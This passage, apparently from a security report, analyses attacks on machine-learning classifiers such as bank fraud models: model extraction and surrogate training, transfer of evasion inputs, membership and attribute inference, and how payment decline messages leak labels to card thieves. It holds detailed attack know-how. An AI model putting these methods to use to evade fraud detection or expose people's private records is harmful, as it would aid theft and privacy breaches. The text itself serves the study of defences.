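True labels show which payments are actually fraudulent, which can differ from the ones the bank flags. Suppose that in this simple world every payment above £600 is fraudulent and every other payment is genuine, but the bank has set its cut-off at £700 to avoid annoying customers. Someone with a list of true labels and no access to the bank would learn the £600 figure, while someone with ten queries would learn the £700 cut-off. Only a person with both figures would know that frauds between £600 and £700 get through, but the thief needs only the cut-off.

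Jagielski and colleagues extended this kind of search to a small neural network with one hidden layer, in which each unit switches on at some threshold. The attacker moves along a straight line through the space of possible inputs and looks for points where the slope of the output suddenly changes, because one unit switches at each of them. He uses these points to work out the first layer's weights, then solves for the second layer with ordinary algebra. The attack uses no true labels, but it requires the model's raw numerical outputs to high precision, which a customer at a till doesn't see.

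To copy a deeper network, an attacker usually trains a surrogate on the target's answers, but the surrogate is an imperfect copy for reasons that true labels can't remove. Jagielski and colleagues gave an attacker the target's exact training images and settings for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing pictures. The surrogate agreed with the target on 93.4% of ordinary test images, 67.1% of images altered to fool the target and 60.2% of random noise. Holding random training choices constant, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, raised agreement on ordinary images only to 93.7%. The surrogate was least reliable away from ordinary images, where an evasion attacker needs it to match the target.

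### Training a surrogate on true labels

An outsider who has inputs with their true labels can train a surrogate without querying the target. Miller and colleagues argue that good labelled data from the same domain is enough to train a classifier that performs about as well as the target. They also point out that an attacker who sends thousands of random queries reveals himself, because random inputs look nothing like real ones. If he trains on true labels instead, the target's operator has no queries to detect, limit or charge for. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) assumes such an attacker, who trains his surrogate on public, labelled records of network traffic and first contacts the target when he attacks it.

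Jagielski and colleagues compared true labels with a target's outputs as training data for a surrogate. The target was an image classifier trained on a billion Instagram photographs. The attacker trained the same surrogate on ImageNet photographs, using either their true labels or the target's scores for them. The table gives the results in per cent, using a lenient measure based on each model's five highest-ranked classes.

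| Surrogate and share of ImageNet used | Accuracy, true labels | Accuracy, target's scores | Fidelity, true labels | Fidelity, target's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 10% | 81.86 | 82.71 | 82.95 | 84.18 |
| ResNet-200, 10% | 83.50 | 84.81 | 84.96 | 86.36 |
| ResNet-50, 100% | 92.45 | 93.00 | 93.93 | 94.64 |
| ResNet-200, 100% | 93.70 | 94.26 | 95.11 | 96.24 |

The target's scores gave slightly better results than true labels in every comparison, and they helped fidelity a little more than accuracy, as one would expect. With all the photographs, the larger surrogate reached a fidelity of 95.11% on true labels alone, and about 1.3 million queries to the target added 1.13 points. Using ten times as many photographs added roughly ten points.

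Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion about accuracy in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*. They gave an attacker part of the target's training data and trained surrogates on the target's full scores, its predicted classes or the true labels. On CIFAR-10 and on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, all three kinds of surrogate learned at about the same speed and were almost equally accurate. The amount of relevant data affected accuracy far more. On CIFAR-10, a surrogate trained by querying the target was 79.21% accurate with 10% of the training images and 92.09% accurate with 50%, compared with 95.54% for the target. Shafran and colleagues conclude that the target mainly provides labels, and that getting them this way is not necessarily cheap.

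The result for predicted classes was almost inevitable, because the attacker queried the target with the target's own training images, and a network of this quality usually classifies nearly all of those correctly. Shafran and colleagues also did not test fidelity, so their result applies to an attacker who wants a working model but not to one who wants to find the target's errors.

Their cost estimates show when labels are worth stealing. Paying a commercial service to label all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images would cost about $2,000 to $2,400. An attack that needs 20 million queries makes sense at that price only if each query costs less than $0.00012. Nobody therefore needs to steal labels for pictures of everyday animals and vehicles, or query a model to get them. Shafran and colleagues name medical data as an exception, because it is expensive to collect and label. Payment data is an even clearer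 exception, because no hired worker can tell from a payment record whether the cardholder made the purchase.

No extraction study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have isolated the effect of true labels. The study of graph models varies which public datasets the attacker may query with, and the network-traffic study gives every attacker the same labels. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (2026), a review of attacks that exploit a model's explanations of its decisions, does not rank extraction methods across papers because many comparisons change the data, the surrogate's design and the choice of queries at once. The older experiments tested true labels instead of the target's outputs. An attacker with a stolen label file and a working account would have both, and how much the labels would add to the outputs is unknown.

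### Whether an attack on the surrogate works on the target

A surrogate is useful for evasion only if the inputs that fool it also fool the target, a property called transfer. Miller and colleagues measured transfer on CIFAR-100 with a small surrogate trained by querying a larger target. Targeted attacks succeeded against the larger model 56% of the time, and untargeted ones over 80% of the time. These figures are several years old and describe one pair of models, but they fit the usual pattern of targeted attacks transferring less well than untargeted ones.

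Newer targeted results on the same dataset depend heavily on the target class, so a single average for targeted transfer hides large differences. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) uses CLIP, a public model trained to match images with text, as its surrogate for many target models. Its attack made a ResNet model predict "bicycle" in 95.3% of cases and "road" in 14.6%.

Most published transfer figures also assume that the attacker has the target's own training data. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) dropped this assumption in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*. They collected about two million pictures from the web, removed mislabelled ones by hand from the classes they needed, and trained surrogates on up to 25 classes without querying the target. Their attacks cut the accuracy of standard ImageNet networks by 20.51% with a single two-class surrogate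 and by up to 61.02% with a group of four surrogates. When the same groups of surrogates had the target's training data and all 1,000 of its classes, the cut was about 4 to 11 points larger than the best result without that data and those classes.

Jalwana and colleagues then let the attacker query the target as well. With two-class surrogates, this improved the attack by 3.5% or 5.1%, depending on how the attacker made the query images. Most of the attack's success therefore came from the attacker's own labelled data. The attacker got those labels by using a search engine and looking at the images, but someone who collected unlabelled payment records could not label them that way.

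An attacker also can't learn from true labels how the operator trained the target. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) tested nine transfer attacks on 181 models, some of which had defences against altered inputs. Attacks worked better when the surrogate and target were both defended or both undefended. Against undefended CIFAR-10 targets, undefended surrogates reduced accuracy by 49.20 points more than the best defended surrogate did. Against defended targets, even the weakest defended surrogate beat the undefended ones, but by only 4.61 points. An attacker with a complete set of labels could train either kind of surrogate, but couldn't work out from the labels which one he needs.

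Differences in class balance also make a fraud model harder to attack. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023) trained surrogates and targets on two-class image tasks with different proportions of each class, and found that a mismatch in these proportions can greatly hinder transfer. If an attacker trains a surrogate on a leaked list of 100 frauds matched with 100 genuine payments, half of its training data is fraudulent, while the share in the bank's training data is closer to one in a hundred. To correct the mismatch, the attacker needs to know the overall fraud rate and have plenty of genuine payments.

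The attacker also can't easily check in advance whether his attack will work. In experiments that attacked a hundred target models at a time, *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) found that tests on an attacker's own models did not reliably predict the results on someone else's. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) also notes that transfer attacks are not guaranteed to succeed. This uncertainty hardly matters to a spammer who sends a million messages, but a thief with three stolen cards might prefer to imitate a fraud that he knows got through.

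### Ranking what an attacker knows

Fenaux and Kerschbaum offer a framework for comparing attackers who know different things. They sort knowledge into four categories: the model, the data, the training method and any defences. Within a category, one source of information ranks above another if it contains the second or if a computer could efficiently work out the second from it. Scores rank above predicted classes, for example, because the predicted class is the one with the highest score. For some pairs of sources, neither ranks above the other. Nobody can work out a bank's decisions from a list of true labels, or the true labels from its decisions, so an attacker with both knows more than an attacker with only one.

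Their survey of recent image attacks suggests that knowledge of the data can partly replace knowledge of the model. On undefended CIFAR-10 networks, the best attack with full access to the model succeeded 99.96% of the time. An attack with no access to the target, but with its training data, loss function and training algorithm, succeeded 92.62% of the time. Another attack with no access and only unrelated data succeeded 47.19% of the time. On ImageNet, the best transfer attack with the training data had a success rate of 93.48%.

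The size of the effect is uncertain. The attacks come from different papers with different limits on how much an image may change, and Fenaux and Kerschbaum call the 47.19% unreliable because that attack targeted a custom network. The attacker's knowledge of the training method also contributed to the 92.62%. They conclude that the value of each kind of information depends on what else the attacker has. Training data adds little for an attacker who already has the model's parameters but seems critical for one who has no access to the model.

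None of this separates the labels from the rest of the data. Fenaux and Kerschbaum define every dataset as a set of inputs paired with labels, and in their formal version of an attack that starts from a real input, the attacker also receives its true label. Miller and colleagues dispute this assumption. The ranking does not include a competitor who has a million payment records but doesn't know which were fraudulent. It could easily place him below an attacker who has the same records with labels, since that attacker can discard the labels. The survey does not measure how much less often the competitor's attacks would succeed.

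## How true labels help expose training data

True labels can also help an outsider with membership inference, which is determining whether the operator trained on a person's record that the outsider already has. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated the attack on classifiers built with Google's and Amazon's commercial training services. One of the datasets held hospital discharge records, where even a person's presence in the data can be private.

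*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that predicts from physical measurements how cancer patients react to a drug. An attacker who has a woman's measurements can't tell from the prediction whether she has cancer, but if he finds out that her record was in the training data, he knows that she does. The true label is her reaction to the drug, which a stranger who got hold of her measurements may well not know.

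### Why the attacker needs the label

Training lowers a model's loss on its training records, so the loss usually ends up lower on them than on similar records that are new to the model. For a classifier, the usual loss on an input $x$ with true label $y$ is

$$L = -\ln p_y,$$

where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives to the true class. A low loss therefore suggests that the record was in the training data.

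Suppose the bank's model gives a payment a 91% chance of being fraud. If the payment is fraudulent, the loss is $-\ln 0.91 \approx 0.09$, as expected for a training record. If it is genuine, the loss is $-\ln 0.09 \approx 2.41$, and the bank probably didn't train on it, because training would have lowered the loss. The model's output is the same in both cases, so the attacker can't compute the loss without the true label.

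Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, formalised the attack as a test in which the attacker is given the true label. A coin flip decides whether he gets a record from the training set or a fresh one from the same population. He receives the record's input and true label, has access to the model, and must say whether the record was in the training set. His advantage is the share of training records he correctly identifies minus the share of fresh records he wrongly identifies as training records. It is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack.

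The simplest attack calls a record a member of the training set whenever the model classifies it correctly. Choquette-Choo and colleagues name it the gap attack, because its accuracy on an equal mix of members and non-members is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{training accuracy} - \text{test accuracy}}{2}.$$

An attacker who knows the true labels can guess that a person was in the training data whenever the model labels that person's record correctly. If the model is 99% accurate on its training data and 85% accurate on new data, and the attacker tests 500 members and 500 non-members, 57% of the guesses are right. The attacker correctly identifies 495 members and 75 non-members, but also mistakes 425 non-members for members, so only 54% of the people guessed to be in the data were in it. The "not a member" guesses are right 94% of the time, but they expose much less.

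The gap attack is useless without true labels. If the attacker uses the model's prediction as a substitute label, as he can in an evasion attack, every prediction counts as correct and he calls every record a member.

### Attacks that measure the loss

*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) describes thirteen attacks, most of them built on the loss or the model's confidence. A loss-threshold attack from Yeom and colleagues classifies a record as a member if its loss is below the average for training records. The attacker doesn't know that average but can estimate it by training a shadow model, a surrogate whose training records he knows.

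A single loss threshold can mistake easy cases for members of the training data. Suppose a bank's model gives the true class a probability of 95% for a routine supermarket payment and 80% for an unusual foreign one. The supermarket payment has the lower loss. However, models trained without either payment give the true class probabilities of 94% and 40%, respectively. The bank's model barely raises the probability for the supermarket payment but doubles it for the foreign one, so the foreign payment is more likely to be a member.

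Reference-model attacks make this comparison systematically. LiRA, the Likelihood Ratio Attack, trains some models with the record and some without it. It records each model's rescaled confidence in the true class and fits a bell curve to each group. If $s$ is the same measure for the target model, the attack computes

$$\Lambda = \frac{\Pr(s \mid \text{record included})}{\Pr(s \mid \text{record left out})}$$

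and calls the record a member when the ratio is high. LiRA needs 32 to 256 extra models. A cheaper offline version trains only models that leave the record out, and a newer attack, RMIA, compares the record with other records so that it can work with one to four models.

Reference models also need labelled training data. An attacker who has none could ask the target to label his records, as in model extraction, or use an unrelated dataset for some attacks. In *ML-Leaks*, Salem, Zhang and colleagues (2018) trained a shadow model on newsgroup posts to learn what a model's confidence scores look like for members and non-members. They then used what they learned to attack an image classifier trained on CIFAR-100, reaching 94% precision (the share of claimed members that were real) and 93% recall (the share of members found). An attacker could therefore practise on somebody else's data even if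 the bank kept its labels secret.

### Using confidence when the label is unknown

An attacker who sees a model's scores but not the true label can use the highest score in place of the true label's score. In their simplest attack, Salem and colleagues query the model once for each record and classify the record as a member of the training set if its highest score is above a threshold. This is the loss-threshold attack with the predicted class in place of the true label, since the loss $-\ln p$ falls as the score $p$ rises.

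With the same threshold, set above 50%, the two attacks can disagree only about records that the model misclassifies. In the earlier example, these are 5 members and 75 non-members out of 1,000 records. With the true labels, the attacker sees that all 80 have a high loss and calls them non-members, which is correct for 75. Without the labels, he calls a misclassified record a member whenever the model is confident in its wrong answer. If that happens for half of each group, having the labels gives him about 35 more correct answers per 1,000 records, raising his accuracy by 3.5 percentage points. If the model is confident in all its mistakes, the increase is seven points, which equals the gap attack's entire advantage over guessing.

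The bank's model misclassifies 1.19% of new payments, so under the same assumptions labels could add at most about 0.6 points. But it misses 20% of new frauds, so if it had learned its training frauds perfectly, labels could add up to ten points for an attacker interested only in fraud victims.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues list the knowledge each attack requires. Of the eleven entries, which include their own three attacks, only two don't need the true label, and one of these is the confidence attack from Salem and colleagues. Every listed attack that receives only the predicted class from the model also needs the true label, so a "label-only" attack uses both the predicted label and the true one.

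They also credit Salem and colleagues with showing that label-free attacks can often match attacks that use the true labels. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. On CIFAR-100, a label-free attack with one shadow model had 95% precision and 95% recall, against 95% and 94% for the original attack by Shokri and colleagues. This comparison is evidence about labels only if the original attack used them, and later papers disagree on whether it did. Choquette-Choo and colleagues list it as needing the true label, but *Practical Blind Membership Inference Attack via Differential Comparisons* (Hui, Yang and colleagues, 2021) lists it in a similar table as working without the label. Salem and colleagues also found their simple confidence attack only slightly worse than their shadow-model attacks, but none of these attacks used the record's true label, so the comparison mostly measures the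 value of a shadow model.

The CIFAR-100 model was also an easy target. Its accuracy was only 22% on new images, 78 points lower than on its training images. By the formula above, the gap attack would have been right 89% of the time.

### The same attack with and without labels

In a more direct test, Hui and colleagues distinguish four kinds of attacker by whether they know the model's design and whether they know the true labels of the records they query. All four see the model's scores. Hui and colleagues treat the attacker who knows neither as the normal case, because labels can be expensive. For example, a specialist has to grade retina photographs.

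Their attack, BlindMI, begins by making a few records that are almost certainly not in the training data, for instance by running photographs through a filter that picks out edges. Twenty are enough. The attacker queries the model on these and on the records he is curious about, and keeps the three highest scores for each. If he has true labels, he keeps the two highest and the score of the true class. He then measures how far apart the two groups are:

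$$D = \| m_{\text{suspect}} - m_{\text{non-member}} \|.$$

Here each $m$ is the average of one group's retained scores, after a transformation that makes differences between the groups easier to detect. The attacker moves one suspect record into the non-member group and recalculates $D$. Moving a member brings the groups closer by mixing them, while moving a non-member pushes them apart by leaving a purer group of members. The attacker reclassifies records as non-members if moving them pushes the groups apart. He repeats the process until no more records move, then classifies the remaining records as members.

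The table shows F1 scores in per cent. F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only if both are high. The middle columns give the best score among three comparison attacks that don't use labels and the best among three that require them.

| Dataset | Best comparison attack, no labels | Best comparison attack, labels | BlindMI, no labels | BlindMI, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 40.6 | 56.2 | 64.2 | 66.0 |
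| EyePACS (retinas) | 71.1 | 73.8 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| CH-MNIST (tumour tissue) | 71.7 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 77.2 |
| Location (check-ins) | 78.4 | 83.3 | 86.2 | 87.3 |
| Purchase-50 (shopping) | 59.6 | 72.1 | 78.0 | 79.9 |
| Texas (hospital stays) | 76.8 | 83.4 | 85.5 | 86.7 |
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 92.8 | 85.6 | 93.9 | 94.8 |
| Birds-200 (bird photographs) | 71.4 | 86.4 | 96.8 | 97.2 |

Labels improved BlindMI on all eight datasets, but by no more than 2.9 points. On seven of them, BlindMI without labels did better than every comparison attack that used labels. Hiding labels therefore does little to stop an attacker who can see scores and has a good enough attack.

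Labels helped the comparison attacks more, and Hui and colleagues point to the rise of 12.5 points on Purchase-50. That rise is partly due to a weak starting point. Half the records in these tests were members, so calling every record a member gives a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of 66.7%. The best label-free comparison attack on Purchase-50 scored lower than that, as did every attack on Adult, including BlindMI. Measured against calling every record a member, labels gained 5.4 points on Purchase-50.

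The 15-point rise on Birds-200 is real. The best attack with labels there was the gap attack, whose 76.1% precision implies that the model classified only about 31% of new photographs correctly. True labels should help most when accuracy on new photographs is this low, because an attacker who knows the species can immediately rule out the large share of non-members that the model misclassifies.

Hui and colleagues also found the simple confidence attack less dependable than Salem and colleagues had. Its F1 score was 92.8% on CIFAR-100, 22.7% on Location and 0.67% on Texas. The low scores may be due to the threshold, which Salem and colleagues set by querying the model with random inputs. They had warned that this wouldn't work for data such as Adult, where the range of each field is unclear.

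### Hiding the scores makes labels more valuable

An operator can try to stop these attacks by hiding or distorting the scores. One defence, MemGuard, adds noise to the scores without changing the predicted class. Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested it on four datasets of personal records. The table shows each attack's accuracy in per cent on an equal mix of members and non-members.

| Dataset | Score-based attack, no defence | Score-based attack, MemGuard | Gap attack, either way | Noise attack, either way |
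|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 84.0 | 50.0 | 73.9 | 80.3 |
| Purchase | 86.1 | 50.0 | 67.1 | 87.4 |
| Location | 92.6 | 50.0 | 72.1 | 89.2 |
| Adult | 59.9 | 50.0 | 58.7 | 58.7 |

MemGuard reduced the score-based attack to guessing but had no effect on the other two, which use only the predicted class and the true label. Their noise attack queries the model with many slightly altered copies of a record and counts how often the prediction stays correct, because predictions tend to be more stable for training records. They used 10,000 queries per record in this test, but a related attack on CIFAR-10 needed about 2,500, at an estimated cost of $0.25 per record. Hui and colleagues also found that attacks that used true labels generally did better against MemGuard than those that didn't.

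An attacker can partly substitute true labels for confidence scores, or scores for labels, so hiding only one still leaves the other. On CIFAR-100, an attack that used only whether the model's prediction was right, without scores or altered copies of the input, was 83.5% accurate at telling whether an example was in the training data. The best attack Choquette-Choo and colleagues devised reached 89.2%.

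If the operator hides both, the attacker might still learn something by altering a record and seeing how often the prediction changes, whether or not the original prediction was right. But he would lose the rule that treats misclassified records as likely non-members. *Graph-Level Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (Dai and Lu, 2025) builds this rule into an attack on models that classify graphs such as molecules. A graph's score is the share of its altered copies that the model still classifies correctly, or zero if the original prediction is wrong. The attack was up to 82.5% accurate. Choquette-Choo and colleagues gave their attacker the true labels throughout, so their results don't show how well he would do without the rule.

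Reducing overfitting helps defend against attackers with or without labels. When Salem and colleagues trained the CIFAR-100 model with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, the precision of their attack fell from 95% to 61% and its recall from 95% to 60%. The model's accuracy fell by only one point. Differential privacy adds noise during training so that no single record can change the resulting model much. Yeom and colleagues prove that this limits an attacker's advantage to at most $e^{\varepsilon} - 1$, where a smaller $\varepsilon$ means more noise. The limit is about 0.11 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, but when $\varepsilon$ is above 0.69 it exceeds 1 and gives no guarantee. Choquette-Choo and colleagues needed $\varepsilon$ above 100 to keep a model about as accurate as an undefended one. Stronger noise made the attacks less effective but greatly reduced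 accuracy unless the model had first been trained on public data.

### Working out a hidden field

In attribute inference, the attacker has part of a record and tries to infer the rest. Yeom and colleagues describe early work by Fredrikson and colleagues on drug-dosing models, in which the attacker had part of a patient's medical record and tried to infer her genotype.

For example, suppose 30% of patients carry a gene variant that usually calls for a low dose. The attacker knows a patient's age, weight and correct dose, which is low. He queries the model twice, and it predicts "low" with the variant filled in and "high" without it. He also knows that when a patient's correct dose is low, the model predicts "low" 90% of the time and "high" 10% of the time.

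Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, give the rule from a later attack by Fredrikson and colleagues. The attacker chooses the value $t$ of the hidden field that maximises

$$\Pr[t] \cdot \Pr[\text{model predicts } y'_t \mid \text{true label is } y],$$

where $y'_t$ is the model's prediction with $t$ filled in. For the patient above, the variant scores $0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.27$ and its absence scores $0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.07$. He concludes that she carries the variant, at odds of nearly four to one. Without her dose, he would have known only that 30% of patients carry it, and would have guessed that she didn't.

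The attacker can't use the model's own prediction in place of the true label, because the prediction depends on the field he is trying to find. Each guess at the field produces its own prediction, and he can't tell which is right. He could, however, use the decision made in the patient's case. If her doctor prescribed the dose the model recommended, the prescription shows what the model predicted from her real genotype. To block this attack, an operator has to withhold decisions as well as true labels, which is impractical here because the patient needs to know her dose to take it.

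Later attacks use the true label in other ways. Yeom and colleagues complete the record with each possible value, run a membership test on each version, and choose the most common value among those that pass. Jayaraman and Evans simplify this by choosing the value that makes the model most confident in the true class. An attack by Mehnaz and colleagues first checks which values lead to a correct prediction. If only one does, it chooses that value, and otherwise it compares confidence scores. (Inferring the label itself from data that business partners exchange during training is a separate problem, which a later section covers.)

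### The imputation objection

Jayaraman and Evans argue that most of this success does not depend on the target model. Since the 1970s, statisticians have filled gaps in survey data by predicting missing fields from known ones, which is called imputation. If most patients of a certain age and postcode belong to one ethnic group, anyone with a sample of similar records can guess the ethnicity of another such patient without using the model. An attack therefore shows that the model leaks something only if it is more accurate than this guess.

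One study tested existing attacks that try to infer a person's gender, race or ethnicity, using census and Texas hospital records. In three of four tests, always guessing the most common value was more accurate than three of the attacks that query the model. Only an attack that combined the model's confidence with imputation consistently beat that guess, and it was about as accurate as imputation alone.

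Withholding the true label would stop the attacks that go through the model, since they all need it. But the attacker could still use imputation, which in Jayaraman and Evans's version predicts the hidden field from only the record's other fields and worked about as well. This weakens the case for keeping labels secret to protect hidden fields.

The objection is weaker when the attacker has little data, because imputation depends on it. In another test, each method selected the 100 patients it rated most likely to be Hispanic. The table shows what percentage of them were Hispanic, by the number of similar records the attacker could learn from.

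| Method | 5,000 records | 500 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation, no model | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Querying the model | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| Inspecting the model's parameters | 64% | 51% | 50% |

With 5,000 records, imputation, an attack that only queried the model, and an attack that inspected its parameters performed too similarly to rank. With 50 records, the query attack did somewhat better than imputation, and the parameter attack did twice as well. The parameter attack looks for units in the network whose activity is correlated with the hidden value. Differential privacy did not prevent this attack, because the model had learned a pattern in the population and the noise hides only individual records.

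Whether this counts as a leak depends on the comparison. Yeom and colleagues compare people in the training data with people outside it, because they want to measure the harm of contributing a record. By that standard, a model that reveals everyone's ethnicity equally well does no extra harm to its contributors. Jayaraman and Evans compare an attacker who has the model with one who doesn't, and count a better guess about a person as a privacy risk whether or not she was in the data. Their standard seems better suited to deciding what to keep from outsiders, since a patient whose ethnicity is exposed is unlikely to care how the attacker learned it.

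### How realistic the attacks are

Jebreel and colleagues (March 2026) doubt that membership inference is much of a threat in practice. They paired the thirteen attacks with the datasets used in the original papers, giving 61 combinations, and checked these against four conditions.

| Condition | Test | Met by |
|---|---|---|
| The target is not overfitted | Training accuracy at most 10 points above test accuracy | 10 of the 37 combinations with enough data |
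| The target is good enough to deploy | Test accuracy within 5% of the best known | 12 of the 50 with enough data |
| The attack is reliable | At least 95% precision when one candidate in ten is a member | 16 of 61 |
| The attack is affordable | At most one extra model, with simple methods and few queries | 5 of 13 attacks |

No attack met all four criteria at once. Two came close on MNIST. One was reliable but needed 50 extra models, and the other needed fewer resources but was unreliable.

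The third condition exposes a weakness in most published results, which assume that half the candidates are members. If the share is $p$, precision is

$$\frac{p \times \text{TPR}}{p \times \text{TPR} + (1-p) \times \text{FPR}},$$

where TPR is the share of members the attack recognises and FPR is the share of non-members it wrongly accuses. For the gap attack on the 99%/85% model, precision falls from 54% to 11% when only one candidate in ten is a member, which is barely better than picking people at random. The 97% precision that Shokri and colleagues reported on CIFAR-100 falls to 78%. LiRA stays above 95% on CIFAR-10, but at that setting it recognises only 2.2% of the members.

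Jebreel and colleagues argue that an attacker can be certain of someone's secret only if the training set covers the entire population, since otherwise the matching record might belong to somebody else. But if the set covers everyone, a person's membership in it isn't secret. They conclude that defences with serious drawbacks, such as differential privacy, are often unjustified, and that regulators may be overestimating the risk.

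The criticism of the experiments is convincing, but the conclusion goes further than the evidence. Many combinations fail because the original researchers attacked weak or overfitted models, which leaves open how the same attacks would do against better ones. The review does cite a separate evaluation in which LiRA's performance collapsed under realistic conditions. But a small hospital may deploy an overfitted model because it has few patients, and extra models take little computing to train when the data is a modest table of records. Certainty is also too strict a standard. If an attack raises the chance that someone attended an addiction clinic from 10% to 78%, an employer who sees the result may act on it without proof.

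The thirteen attacks do not include BlindMI or those of Choquette-Choo and colleagues. Hui and colleagues tested BlindMI with an attacker who had the true labels and with up to 39 non-members for every member. They report an F1 score above 50%, compared with less than 30% for older attacks. That is much better than guessing, but BlindMI's precision was probably still well below 95%.

Jebreel and colleagues give the attacker the true label in their formal definition of the attack, with no separate condition for whether he could know it. Their requirement that his knowledge be plausible could cover this. Applying that requirement to labels would change little for photographs of birds, since anyone with a field guide can work out the label. For payments or drug reactions, it would rule out the gap attack and every loss-based attack unless the attacker had another source for the outcome.

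## Withholding outcomes from the people a model judges

An attacker can often learn the outcome of a case from the operator, because operators routinely tell people what happened to their payments, applications and posts. Some of this is unavoidable, since a shopper can see whether her payment went through. The operator chooses how much more to say, and a careless reply can reveal the model's prediction, a rule applied alongside the model, or the true label. But saying less leaves people whom the model has misjudged with no way to correct the mistake, and in some businesses it makes the operator's own decisions less accurate.

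### What one case gives away

Suppose a thief types a stolen card number into a web shop, and the shop replies, "Declined. This card has been reported stolen." The reply reveals both the decision and a label, the bank's record of the cardholder's report. The thief learns that the bank knows about the theft and that the card is now useless to him. If the reply were "Declined, suspected fraud", he would learn that a model had flagged this payment, and that the same card might still work for a different one.

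A shop can reveal the same thing without stating a reason. If it writes "card declined" when an account is empty and "we cannot process this order" when a fraud model rejects the order, anyone can work out what each message means by trying to pay once with an empty card of their own and comparing the messages.

An extra check, such as a request to confirm the payment with a code sent to the cardholder's phone, reveals an intermediate decision. If the bank asks for codes only when the score falls in a middle band, the request also reveals the approximate score. It doesn't reveal the true label, though the bank learns something about the label from whether the code comes back.

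Account closures are harder to interpret, because the bank might have received a chargeback, seen a run of high scores or decided that the customer was unprofitable. By contrast, a cardholder who gets a replacement card "because of fraud on your account" learns the true label of a payment she may not have noticed.

A successful appeal reveals the most. When a bank writes that it has reviewed the case and its original decision was wrong, it discloses the old decision, the new one and the label it now has on file. A fraudster who wins an appeal by deceiving the reviewer learns that the bank has recorded his fraud as legitimate and may train its next model on that label.

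| What the person sees | Decision | True label |
|---|---|---|
| "Declined, card reported stolen" | Yes | Yes, as the bank has recorded it |
| "Declined, suspected fraud" | Yes | No, only the prediction |
| "Declined" | Yes | No |
| A request for a code | Yes, an intermediate one | No |
| Account closed | Yes | Sometimes |
| Appeal upheld | Yes, old and new | Yes, as the bank has recorded it |

The last column matters most to the intruder on a shop's server, who sees other people's payment records and the replies to them. Each "reported stolen" reply gives him a payment labelled as fraud, and a few thousand payments with such replies would be the start of a training set for a surrogate model.

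### One message for several causes

The payment processor Stripe publishes a list of the codes it sends to shops when a card payment fails, with advice on what to tell the customer. It advises shops to conceal the cause for four codes: *fraudulent* (Stripe suspects fraud), *lost_card* and *stolen_card* (somebody has reported the card lost or stolen), and *merchant_blacklist* (the payment matches an entry on the shop's own block list). Stripe tells shops to present all four as *generic_decline*, which normally means that the bank gave no reason or that Stripe's fraud tools blocked the payment.

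A generic reply merges a prediction, two recorded labels and a hand-written rule into one message. A thief would want to respond differently to each. He would discard a card that its owner had reported, change the payment if the model had flagged it, and change his email address if the shop had blocked it. Because the reply is the same in every case, he has to guess which response is needed.

A generic reply only partly hides the concealed reasons, because the list lets shops name harmless causes. They can tell a customer that she mistyped the card number, security code or postcode, that her card has expired, or that her account has too little money. A generic reply therefore rules all of these out. Suppose that of 100 declined payments, 40 fail for lack of funds, 15 because of a typing error or an expired card, 30 because the bank refuses without explanation, and 15 for one of the four concealed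 reasons. Before reading the message, the thief should put the chance of a concealed reason at 15%. After a generic reply, the chance rises to 15 in 45, or one in three.

The shop could keep the chance at 15% by giving the same reply to all 100, but then the 55 customers who could have retyped a number or used another card would not know to do so. Stripe's compromise gives up some secrecy to help them, which seems reasonable for a shop.

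Specific replies also make guessing easier. A card's security code usually has three digits, so there are 1,000 possibilities, and its expiry date might fall in any of about 60 months. If the shop says which field is wrong, an attacker can find one field and then the other in at most 1,060 attempts. If it says only that something is wrong, the attacker may need 60,000. Similarly, any system that reports separately on each condition it checks lets an attacker replace one large search with several small ones.

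Shops have to conceal the reason for a decline themselves, because Stripe passes on everything the bank tells it. A shop that displays the raw code defeats the measure. Some of the advice to shops is also inconsistent. Two further codes, *pickup_card* and *restricted_card*, can mean that the card has been reported lost or stolen, but the only advice listed for them is to send the customer to her bank. For payment methods other than cards, one ready-made error message states that the payment provider has labelled the customer as high risk. The table has no instruction to disguise this message, although it has one for a lost or stolen card.

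Banks also withhold some decline reasons from Stripe, so Stripe can't leak them. For about a dozen card decline codes, including *do_not_honor* and *security_violation*, Stripe's explanation is that the bank declined the card for an unknown reason.

### Scores, alarms and limits on queries

Publishing scores undoes much of this work. Suppose a bank declines two slightly different payments but shows the customer a score of 0.91 for the first and 0.84 for the second. He then knows that the change helped, which he could not have learned from the decisions alone. *Input threats*, guidance from the security non-profit OWASP, lists hiding the model's confidence among its general controls because many attacks rely on detailed output. It notes that this doesn't help when attackers have the same model or a similar one and can read the scores there. Hiding scores also doesn't stop attacks that use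 the predicted class and the true label, as MemGuard's failure against them showed.

Some systems run a detector alongside the classifier to look for signs that someone has tampered with an input. An attacker who can copy the classifier usually can't query the detector. Miller and colleagues also warn that if the system answers "don't know" whenever the detector fires, he can query it through the system's answers. He can alter an input, see whether he gets a "don't know", and adjust the input until he doesn't.

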